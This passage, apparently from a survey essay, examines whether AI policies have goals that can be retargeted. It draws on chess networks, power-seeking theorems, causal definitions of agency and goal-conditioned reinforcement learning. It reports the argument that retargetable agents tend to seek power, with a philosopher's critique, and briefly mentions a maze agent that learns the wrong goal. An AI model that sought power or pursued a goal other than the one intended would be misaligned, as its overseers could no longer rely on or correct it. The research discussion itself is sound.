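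The earlier network can fail to win from a completely won position, which bears on whether it has a goal. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all of these as a 100% chance of winning, so several moves may get the top score. The network also has no record of its own earlier moves, so it may switch from one way of winning to another and end up with a draw or even a loss. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. A planner with checkmate as its goal would find it easiest to choose moves when checkmate was close, but this policy needed help there.

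Other work has also found that choosing good single moves doesn't guarantee strong play over a whole game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that extra training on a fixed set of puzzle positions improved a searchless network's tactics while its strength over whole games collapsed, because the puzzles differed from the positions it reached in its own games. Search still makes a network much stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network of 6.3 million parameters was rated 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

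An experiment on chess variants comes close to testing a change of goal. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They then had it play Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because Black's aim is no longer checkmate. The opponents were five weakened levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a program for chess variants. The network came last, but it won some games with the new goal. The paper's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, although its results table implies 45, with 76 the total for both colours.

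The same table gives a rough estimate of retained competence. In ordinary chess the network finished just ahead of Stockfish at level 2, so Fairy-Stockfish at level 2 can serve as the comparison system. Playing Black against the same four opponents, level 2 won 116 of 200 games and the network won 34, which gives R ≈ 0.29. But nobody had edited the network or told it about the new goal. It won some games because capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too, so R here measures how much the two goals overlap.

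### Look-ahead inside the Leela network

A policy that runs in a single pass may still do something like planning within it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela with the external search removed, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The remaining network was a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It takes in a board and gives a probability to each legal move. It keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it computed about particular squares.

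The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To see whether the network uses information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, they made a small change to the board that spoils the solution but hardly affects the weaker network's output. They ran the network on the altered board, copied its internal values for one square at one layer, and inserted them while the network processed the original board.

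For most squares this made little difference. But inserting the values for the third move's square (h4 in the example) at the tenth layer reduced the odds of the right first move enough that a 50% probability would fall to 13%. The researchers also found a component that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that connection would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. They also trained a simple readout on the internal values, and it correctly predicted the third move's destination 92% of the time, against 15% for the same readout on a network with random weights.

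So the network computes a good move two turns ahead and uses it to choose the current one, at least in hard puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same methods and reported that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, though this varies greatly with the position.

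The look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the measurements on puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then drop, and argues that learned preferences for certain kinds of move override a look-ahead that is still working. Whatever mixture of habits and look-ahead these networks contain, they win well with it. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a later Leela network won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, again in a single pass per move.

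These findings make the line between a mapping and a search less sharp than Millidge's formulas suggest. Millidge allows that training an amortized policy might produce a direct optimizer inside it (a mesa-optimizer), but he expects a powerful one to be hard to build in a network with a fixed number of layers and no way to loop or branch. Others reply that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of such networks is large.

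For retargeting, it matters more whether the look-ahead has a replaceable objective, and none of these experiments found one. The third move that the readout recovers is the one that helps to win. If the network only generates continuations that are good for winning, the goal is already part of how it looks ahead, and a pawn keeper could not reuse the mechanism unchanged. A network with look-ahead might still need less retraining for a new goal than one without it, since it would already compute what follows from a move.

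### The case that the policy fails

Apart from choosing whether to play the highest- or lowest-scored move, there is no known way to set the chess network's goal directly. Its inputs describe the board and a candidate move, and every game in its training had the same objective. Making it keep pawns would require rescoring the training data and retraining the network, as it would for Stockfish's own evaluation. The new scores would have to come from a strong engine that plays to keep pawns. This would produce a policy for the new goal, but by retargeting the training process rather than the trained network.

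On the mechanistic view, a policy that fails in this way has only learned the results of another system's optimization. Stockfish compared possible futures, and the network learned to predict the typical results of those comparisons. The single-goal table on the grid is an even clearer case. None of its 25 instructions identifies the corner as the goal, and they stay the same when the goal moves.

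### The case that it has a goal anyway

The behavioural view gives a different verdict. MacDermott and colleagues turn their definition, in which a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal predicts its decisions, into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They start with a utility function U and consider every level of average utility that an agent could attain. For each level they take the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. From this set they pick the policy that best predicts the agent's actions and compare it with pure chance. For a single decision among *n* actions, the score is

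MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[log π′(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where π is the agent's policy and π′ ranges over the set of most random policies.

If the utility of a move is how much nearer it brings the piece to the top right corner, then "right" and "up" are equally good in the centre square. The best predictor therefore gives each a probability of 1/2, while chance gives each of the four moves 1/4. The old grid table's entry for that square is "right", so the table scores log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit there. On the top row, where only "right" helps, it scores 2 bits, the maximum for a choice among four moves. A piece that moved at random would score 0.

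In the centre square, the measure also gives the table 1 bit for the top left corner, because the table reliably moves away from that corner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore suggests a negative score for any policy that does worse than chance. With that correction, the table counts as directed toward one corner and away from the other. A planner that broke ties the same way would get the same scores, because the measure depends only on behaviour. For the same reason, the chess network would presumably score well for winning, whatever happens inside it.

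The result depends on which situations the measurement includes. If the goal is "reach the marked square" and the mark may be on any of the 25 squares, the table's moves fit the goal badly, while the planner's fit it as well as before. Retargetability therefore still matters to some extent on the behavioural view, because a failure to follow the mark is evidence against this particular goal. The table can still have the narrower goal of reaching the top right corner.

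Adam Shimi, who has written on goal-directedness in AI safety, argues for also distinguishing between having a goal and being able to achieve it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would regularly lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say that it had stopped trying to win. Shimi proposes measuring what he calls focus, which is how close a system's behaviour is to the nearest policy that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would produce for a given goal, counting even poor policies from early in training.

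On the grid, a table's agreement with a perfect policy can differ greatly from its success at reaching the goal. Suppose one entry in the original table is changed so that the square below the top right corner sends the piece into the wall instead of up. The table still agrees with a perfect policy for that corner in 24 of 25 squares, but it now reaches the corner from only four. The five-entry edit reaches the new goal from every square, even though 16 of its 25 entries are wrong for a shortest route.

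Shimi acknowledges a gap in his proposal. If the allowed training can be arbitrarily short, any policy counts as a product of training for the goal, because one could train it for no time at all. He would require a minimum amount of training but has no satisfactory rule for setting it. Still, his distinction answers one argument against the chess network. The network's failure at pawn keeping shows that it lacks competence at a second goal, but it could still have the first.

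Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from advanced AI, describes the two kinds of system that the test separates. A system with *clean* goal-directedness has a goal slot beside a "goal-pursuing engine" made up of its knowledge and reasoning, and changing the slot redirects the whole engine. A system with *messy* goal-directedness pursues its goal through a tangle of heuristics and impulses triggered by particular situations, and its goals are hard to tell apart from its beliefs and abilities. He regards this as a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle.

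In one of his examples, a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat a colleague who reasons out each trade, but the same trader would do badly in cryptocurrency. In another, two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work for its own sake, while the other loves animals and wants to donate the wages to animal charities. The second will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects how a person handles a frightened animal. Such people cannot fully use their old abilities for a new goal, so retained competence would be below 1 even if they sincerely adopted the goal.

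Carlsmith expects pressure for speed in a narrow range of situations to favour heuristics, and pressure to adapt across many situations to favour explicit reasoning. A network trained to choose chess moves in one pass is under the first kind of pressure, so one would expect it to be messy, relying on heuristics. Failing the test would then seem to show where the network lies between heuristics and explicit reasoning, while leaving open whether it has a goal at all. A messy policy can be strongly directed toward its one goal, but there is much less reason to worry that somebody could quickly turn it to another purpose.

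### How large may the edit be?

An engineer who may change anything can make every policy pass the retargetability test, just as reshaping the valley redirects Flint's ball. The difficulty is deciding how much change to allow. One researcher raised this question about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. A circuit that can minimize any of three objectives, depending on the prompt, looks like a retargetable optimizer. But suppose that no prompt changes the objective, while altering a parameter inside the circuit does. How much of the circuit could one alter before it became a different circuit rather than the old one with a new target? The researcher suspected that there may be no clear cutoff, as with most definitions in the field.

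On the grid, we can count the bits needed to specify each change. Retargeting the planner takes about 4.6 bits, enough to name one square out of 25. Specifying which five table entries to change, and what to put in them, takes about 26 bits. Specifying the 21-entry edit takes about 56 bits, and writing out a new table takes 58. By this measure, the 21-entry edit is almost a full replacement, while the five-entry edit reuses more than half of the old table.

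However, the count depends on the language used to describe the edit, as it did for the rotated glider gun. Mirroring the table and swapping "left" with "right" changes all 25 entries and gives shortest routes to the new corner, but the instruction fits in one line. The size of the grid matters too. On a 100 by 100 grid, the edit that makes the new corner reachable changes 100 of the 10,000 entries, or 1%, which seems microscopic. The edit that gives shortest routes changes 9,901.

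A more practical standard compares the effort of making the edit with the effort of starting again. Work on AI systems that learn the wrong goal provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task quickly, relative to learning from scratch. For the chess network, we would compare the data needed to turn it into a pawn keeper with the data needed to train a pawn keeper from random weights. The result would be a matter of degree and would give the network some credit for what it has learned about how pieces move and attack. Mészáros and colleagues found that 97% of their network's moves as Black in Horde were legal, so some of that knowledge clearly carries over to unfamiliar games.

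### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks hold goals in a form that anyone could find, so they would not expect a better definition of edit size to settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

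The result does not fully support the conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the limits of their classifier might explain the failure, though a second type of classifier also failed. Reordering a network's internal units also leaves its behavior unchanged, so a pattern shared by many networks is hard to find in their raw weights. Retargeting requires only an edit that works in one particular network, even if the same edit would be useless in another.

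They have a stronger argument about what lies outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. The grid table has the same ambiguity. "Reach the fifth square of the fifth row" and "go as far right and then as far up as possible" describe its behaviour equally well, and nothing inside the table favours either description. The two descriptions imply different behaviour only on a larger grid, for which the table has no entries.

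Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness depends on the chosen model. The retargetability test also depends on choices, because someone has to pick the two goals and the range of situations before measuring, and another person might reasonably pick differently. After that, the test is just counting. The old table reaches the top left corner from 0 of 24 squares, and that number doesn't depend on a theory of goals.

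## Changing the training process instead of the trained policy

The one-goal table on the grid has no slot for a goal, but the procedure that produced it does. If the engineer gives the planner a different corner and copies out its moves again, the new table will be correct for that corner.

Reinforcement learning is similar. A training algorithm takes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or outcome, and adjusts a policy to collect more reward. The finished policy may have no input for a new goal, but giving the algorithm a new reward function is as easy as giving a planner a new destination. A retargetable training algorithm can therefore produce a policy that is not retargetable.

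### A definition for decision procedures

The best-known formal treatment of retargetable processes is Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that in many environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions stays alive and keeps its options open. Turner and Tadepalli show that a weaker condition on how the agent makes decisions, which they call retargetability, is enough to produce this tendency, even if the policy isn't optimal.

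They start with a decision procedure that has a parameter θ, which can be any setting that affects the decision, such as a utility function or a reward function. Θ is the set of allowed settings. For a set of outcomes X, f(X | θ) is the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in X when its setting is θ.

A permutation φ rearranges the parts of θ, for example by swapping the utilities of two outcomes, and φ·θ is the rearranged setting. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all settings that rearranging θ can produce.

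Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ in Θ,

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

So the same permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. A stronger version of the definition requires *n* such permutations. The permuted settings must all lie within Θ, and different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting settings.

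According to the theorem, if a procedure is retargetable from A to B by *n* permutations, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A. This follows by counting, because each setting that favours A has *n* partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner.

The paper's example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. These are the only three outcomes, so A contains the ghost and B contains the two fruits. Suppose the agent picks whichever outcome has the highest utility, and the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The orbit then has six members.

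| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns the first two rows into the third and fourth, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into the last two. The two permutations produce no rows in common, so *n* is 2, and Pac-Man goes to a fruit in twice as many settings as he goes to the ghost.

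This holds even if Pac-Man doesn't choose the best outcome. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also avoids the ghost in four of the six cases. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours the fruits in two cases and the ghost in none, with ties in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, if B contains *n* copies of A. They describe the larger set as the more powerful choice, because Pac-Man can reach several outcomes if he stays alive but can do nothing once he is dead.

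### From ideal agents to trained ones

To apply the theorem to training, let θ be the reward function and let f(X | θ) be the probability that training with θ produces a policy that ends up in X. The paper states that retargetability is then a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a behavior of the trained policy.

The simplest case is a learner that chooses among five slot machines, each with a fixed payout. On most trials it plays the machine that currently looks best, and on a fraction ε of trials it tries one of the others. After T trials it settles on the machine with the highest payout it has seen. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it settles on the best machine with a probability of at least

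1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

If the learner has 100 trials and experiments on one in five, this guarantee is more than 99%. Swapping the first machine's payout with any other's then nearly always changes the learner's final choice. Since there are four other machines to swap with, at least four times as many payout arrangements lead the learner away from the first machine as lead to it. With only five trials, the guarantee drops to 23% and the argument no longer works.

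In general, training has to explore enough to discover the outcomes that the new reward function favours. The paper illustrates this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, and only a key is available in the first room. If keys are worth the most, an algorithm that explores well can train a policy that stays in that room with its key. Swapping the values of keys and swords will then make the algorithm train a policy that leaves to find a sword.

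DQN, a 2015 algorithm, scored zero in this game in published tests, so it never reached even the first key. It would therefore get no reward for any item, and would train the same policy whatever the items were worth. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN is not retargetable away from the first room, while Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is. They speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They base these claims on the structure of the game and earlier results, and did not run either algorithm with exchanged rewards.

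The reward function must also give different items different values. If every item is worth zero, exchanging the values changes nothing, and the policy keeps the network's initial behaviour, which in this game is usually to stay in the first room. The rearranged function must also be one the designers would consider using. If they would only use the first two rows of the Pac-Man table, every exchange that favours a fruit produces a function outside Θ, and the theorem doesn't apply.

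### What the theorem counts

The theorem compares numbers of settings, so it gives a probability only if we also assume how likely each setting is. In the Pac-Man case, the agent avoids the ghost with a probability of two thirds if all six rows are equally likely, but game designers don't choose utilities at random. The conclusion is about a collection of possible agents, and any particular agent may be an exception.

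In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how far such theorems support the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the broader thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and therefore seek it. He argues that no leading defence establishes a version of this thesis strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity. In the Pac-Man example, "power" means only having two fruits within reach, which is far less than the power needed to disempower humanity.

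The theorem is even weaker as a test of whether a policy has a goal. An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random ignores its utility function, yet it counts as retargetable from the ghost to the fruits. The definition only restricts settings that favour the ghost, and there are none, because the agent reaches a fruit two times in three under every setting. An agent that always goes for the cherry passes for the same reason, even though it can't be redirected, while an agent that always goes to the ghost fails.

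The definition also works in one direction only. The agent that maximizes utility is not retargetable from the fruits to the ghost, because a single permutation would have to turn four settings that favour a fruit into four that favour the ghost, and only two settings favour the ghost. Yet this agent is easy to redirect in the ordinary sense, since anyone can give the ghost the highest utility. The paper's technical term therefore differs from retargetability as Flint used it, because the paper's term doesn't require competence or that each goal be available.

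In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit that they speak loosely when they treat a reward function as a description of what the trained agent wants. Reward changes a network during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. They suspect that advanced agents will have internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals, but they label this speculation. A later extension of the theorem to new situations assumes that the trained agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. Neither the theorem nor its extension could show that a chess network trained to copy Stockfish has a goal.

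### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test, which keeps the goal fixed and changes the world. Under this test, agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

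The paper makes this precise with causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U:

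D → X → U

Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which describes how the variable depends on the ones before it. X̃ is the chance *p* of not slipping, Ũ is the chance *q* that the cheese is on the right, and D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter can change *p* or *q*, let the mouse find out, and see whether its rule changes.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Better choice |
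|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that wants the cheese changes its rule when either number crosses one half, so the graph gets arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃. These arrows run in the opposite direction to those between the ordinary variables, because the consequences of an action affect the rule for choosing it.

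Two further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, because it wanted to be in a particular position only to get the cheese. No similar experiment removes its response to Ũ, because the cheese affects nothing else in the graph. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, the mouse no longer responds to anything. The paper's algorithm uses these results to label D as a decision and U as the goal of that decision.

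Unlike retargeting alone, this procedure identifies which variable in a graph is the decision. Kenton and colleagues remark that they don't see how Flint's property could do this, since changing almost any variable alters the outcome. Their own method has a related weakness, because its labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter omits the cheese from the graph, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

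The three-variable graph also can't distinguish a change in the world from a change in what the mouse wants. Lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.1 could mean that the cheese is now usually on the left, or that it is still usually on the right and the mouse now gets its payoff for avoiding it. U depends on X in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires another variable for the cheese's location.

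### Frozen policies

The arrows in the mouse's graph exist only if the mouse can adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the squares repeatedly, so that it learns from earlier rounds. If the ice changes in every round, the mouse learns about the change and adjusts its rule. If the ice changes in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse follows its old rule and usually ends up on the wrong side.

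A frozen policy, one whose training has stopped, keeps following the same rule whatever changes later. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Their other example is a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has rebuilt to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

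The one-goal table behaves like the thermostat. Suppose someone reverses the grid's horizontal controls, so that "right" moves the piece left. A piece that follows the old table now reaches the top right corner only from the four other squares in the last column, where the entries are "up". From the remaining 20 squares, it gets stuck against the left wall. If the engineer gives the planner a correct description of the controls and repeats the original procedure, those 20 entries change from "right" to "left" and the new table works from every square. A planner that runs at the moment of acting needs only the correct description.

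This test and the retargetability test can give different results. The thermostat competently pursues a new target when someone turns its dial, but it can't adapt when its actions have different effects. Conversely, an animal might learn to handle any change in its surroundings in order to stay alive, even though nobody could give it an aim that conflicts with staying alive. It would count as an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents* but fail the retargetability test for that aim.

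### Does the process lend its goal to the policy?

The case for crediting the policy with its process's goal is that the goal explains why the policy is the way it is. The grid table has "right" in the bottom left square because that move starts a shortest route to the top right corner, and with another target the entry might have been different. The rock in the pipe has no such explanation. An observer who looked only at how well the table and the rock perform would miss this difference. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

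But the policy may not have the goal its training process was given. The maze agent from Hubinger and colleagues may learn to go to red things, although it is rewarded for reaching doors. Someone who inferred its goal from the reward function would then wrongly predict that it goes to a blue door. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this mismatch in their footnote on reward.

If its makers' abilities were enough to give a product a goal, bottle caps would also have goals, which the mechanistic view was meant to avoid. A bottle cap and its designers, taken together, adapt when bottles get wider, and the designers could also make a cap that lets air in if someone asked for one.

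Retained competence, the ratio R, doesn't work for training processes either. If the "edit" is training a new policy from scratch with a new reward, the edited system is also the comparison system, so R is 1 however badly the policy performs. For DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, a reward for swords would make R 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A useful measure for processes would have to compare training algorithms on the same new reward with the same budget, and it would then measure the quality of the algorithm.

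Applying the test to the training process therefore evaluates the process rather than the trained policy. It can show that the process can be directed toward many goals, which is useful to know when people will use the process itself. But a policy that failed the test still fails it, and the searchless chess network remains just as hard to redirect toward keeping pawns.

When training never stops, the training process and the trained policy form a single system. For example, if a company retrains a delivery robot's policy every night on the previous day's results, the robot and its training software can together adapt to a closed road by the next morning, and a new reward function can redirect them over a few nights. A robot running a copy of the same policy without the training software can't adapt or be redirected in these ways.

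## Policies that take the goal as an input

A policy is *goal-conditioned* if it takes the goal as an input. An ordinary policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action *a* in a situation *s*, whereas a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also depends on the goal *g*. Someone can therefore change the goal without changing anything the policy has learned. For example, if a delivery robot's makers trained its policy to take the destination as an input, the robot can accept new destinations without its training software.

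### Tables that cover every goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced a method for learning to reach goals that keep changing. A delivery robot that takes orders is a typical case, as Kaelbling explains in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper. The method stores an estimate DG(s, a, g) of how many steps the agent needs to get from *s* to *g* if it starts with action *a* and then takes the best route. When an action brings the agent from *s* to a new situation s′, the method updates the estimate:

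DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + min_a′ DG(s′, a′, g))

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The last bracket contains the step just taken plus the estimated remaining distance. To act, the agent looks up the estimates for its situation and goal and takes the action with the lowest one.

On the five-by-five grid, this requires 2,500 estimates (25 squares, 4 moves and 25 goals), and picking the best move for each square and goal gives the 625-entry table of moves. Learning would be slow if the agent updated only the estimates for its current goal. But a move from one square to the next is informative about the distance to every square, so the agent can update its estimates for all 25 goals at once. Kaelbling reports that with this addition, the agent learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. (Q-learning is a standard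 method for estimating how much reward each action leads to.)

A 100 by 100 grid would need 400 million estimates. Kaelbling therefore proposed using landmarks, much as a driver plans a route to the nearest motorway, along it, and then to the destination. The agent stores estimates only for goals in its own region and for neighbouring landmarks, and uses a smaller table to plan between landmarks. With 100 landmarks, each with a region of 100 squares and at most eight neighbours, this would take about 4.4 million numbers. The routes are somewhat longer, because the agent heads for the next landmark instead of going straight to the goal.

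*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) trained policies for several goals at once on a real robot. Horde is a collection of independent learners, called demons, that learn from the same stream of experience. In one experiment, the robot turned left and right at random while eight demons each learned to maximize a different sensor reading, such as the speed of a wheel or the signal from a charging station. After 100,000 time steps, or just under three hours, the researchers switched off learning and gave control to one demon at a time. All eight performed close to optimally. A single demon that controlled the robot during its own training needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight one after another would have taken about twice as long as training them together.

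Each demon had its own set of about 6,150 weights. The researchers changed the robot's goal by switching control to a different demon. A ninth goal would have required training a ninth demon.

### Universal value functions

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection of demons with one function. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when it enters its goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount γ of 0.9. A square four moves from the goal then has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. V(s, g) is the value of situation *s* when the goal is *g*, and Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action *a* there first. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single function, usually a neural network, that estimates V or Q for any goal in a given set, including goals it was not trained on.

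A UVFA can learn from experience by a version of the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g) + α · (r_g + γ_g · max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g))

The reward r_g depends on the goal. The discount γ_g is zero if the step reached the goal, since nothing more can follow, and γ otherwise. The update is a form of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of one situation in terms of the value of the next, with *g* added to every term. Suppose a piece on the grid moves up into the top right corner. If the corner is the goal, the update moves the estimate toward 1. If the goal is the square to the left of the corner, the reward is 0, but the piece is now one move from the goal, so the update moves the estimate toward 0.9.

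Schaul and colleagues got their best results from a design that processes the situation and the goal separately:

V(s, g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

One network turns the situation into a list of *n* numbers, φ(s), and another turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). To train them, the researchers put known values in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each goal. They found a short list of numbers for each row and each column that approximately reproduce the table when multiplied together, then trained the two networks to produce those lists. This was about ten times faster than training both networks together from the start. In a four-room maze with lists of three numbers, one number seemed to separate corners from the middle of a room, while the other two together identified the room.

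This design makes the goal slot easy to find, because a new goal changes ψ(g) and leaves φ(s) as it was.

The researchers then tested the UVFA on goals they had left out of training. Their main measure, policy quality, is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for optimal behaviour.

| Goals in training | New goals | Result on the new goals |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of the squares in a 7 × 7 room | The other half | A "useful level of quality" |
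| Squares in three rooms of a four-room maze | Squares in the fourth room | Policy quality of 24% ± 8% |
| 29 pellets in the video game Ms. Pac-Man | 5 other pellets | Values similar to those of demons trained for these pellets |

Policy quality equals retained competence when the comparison system is an optimal policy, so R is about 0.24 for the fourth room. A* would score 1 there. The UVFA had some exposure to this room in training, which used its squares as starting points but never as destinations. The two networks shared features, so some of this knowledge could carry over to destinations.

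In a three-room version of the first test, a UVFA trained on half of the goals needed about 1,000 further samples to perform well on the others, while an identical network starting from random weights needed about 100,000.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

A goal-conditioned policy needs successes to learn from, and an untrained agent rarely reaches its goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved this by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. If a hockey player misses the net to the right, the same shot would have scored with the net further to the right. The method repeats five steps:

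1. Choose a goal *g* and a starting situation, and let the agent try to reach *g*.
2. Store each step of the attempt together with *g* and the reward for *g*.
3. Choose a situation g′ that the agent did reach, such as the last one.
4. Store the same steps again as an attempt at g′, with the rewards recalculated.
5. Train the network on a random sample of the stored steps.

Relabelling the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. However, the learning method must be able to learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose.

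The paper's simplest test uses a row of bits. At each step, the agent flips one bit and gets a reward of −1 unless the row then matches the goal. Suppose the row has four bits, the goal is 1110, and the agent fails to reach it in four steps.

| Step | Before | Action | After | Reward for 1110 | Reward for 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | flip bit 4 | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
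| 3 | 1001 | flip bit 1 | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0001 | flip bit 2 | 0101 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step gets the same reward and the agent learns almost nothing. If the goal is relabelled as 0101, the last step counts as a success, so the agent learns that flipping the second bit of 0001 leads to 0101. The DQN algorithm solved this task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved it up to 50 bits with relabelling.

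The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for the puck. The arm learned none of the tasks without relabelling, but it learned all three almost perfectly when the researchers relabelled each step with several situations from later in the same attempt. The researchers also tried some simple rewards based on distance to the target, but the arm solved none of the tasks with these, with or without relabelling.

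The lifting policy was also tested on a real arm without further training, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had learned from exact positions, but the camera system made small errors in locating the box. After retraining in simulation with random errors added, the policy succeeded in all 5 trials. The targets in these experiments came from the same range as in training, so the success rates mostly measure how well the goal input works for familiar kinds of goals.

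### Recent benchmarks and deeper networks

The 2017 networks had three hidden layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained goal-conditioned policies with up to 1,024 layers, without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. A critic learned to tell whether a given goal came later in the same run as a given situation and action, or from a different run. Like a UVFA, the critic has separate networks for the goal and for its other inputs. The policy learned to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the current goal.

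Performance here means how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spends near its goal. Compared with four-layer networks, deeper ones increased performance two- to fivefold in tasks with a robot arm, more than twentyfold in long mazes, and more than fiftyfold in tasks with a simulated human body. The deeper networks outperformed all the other goal-conditioned methods in 8 of 10 tasks. The improvement often came in jumps. With 4 layers, the simulated human fell over or threw itself toward the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

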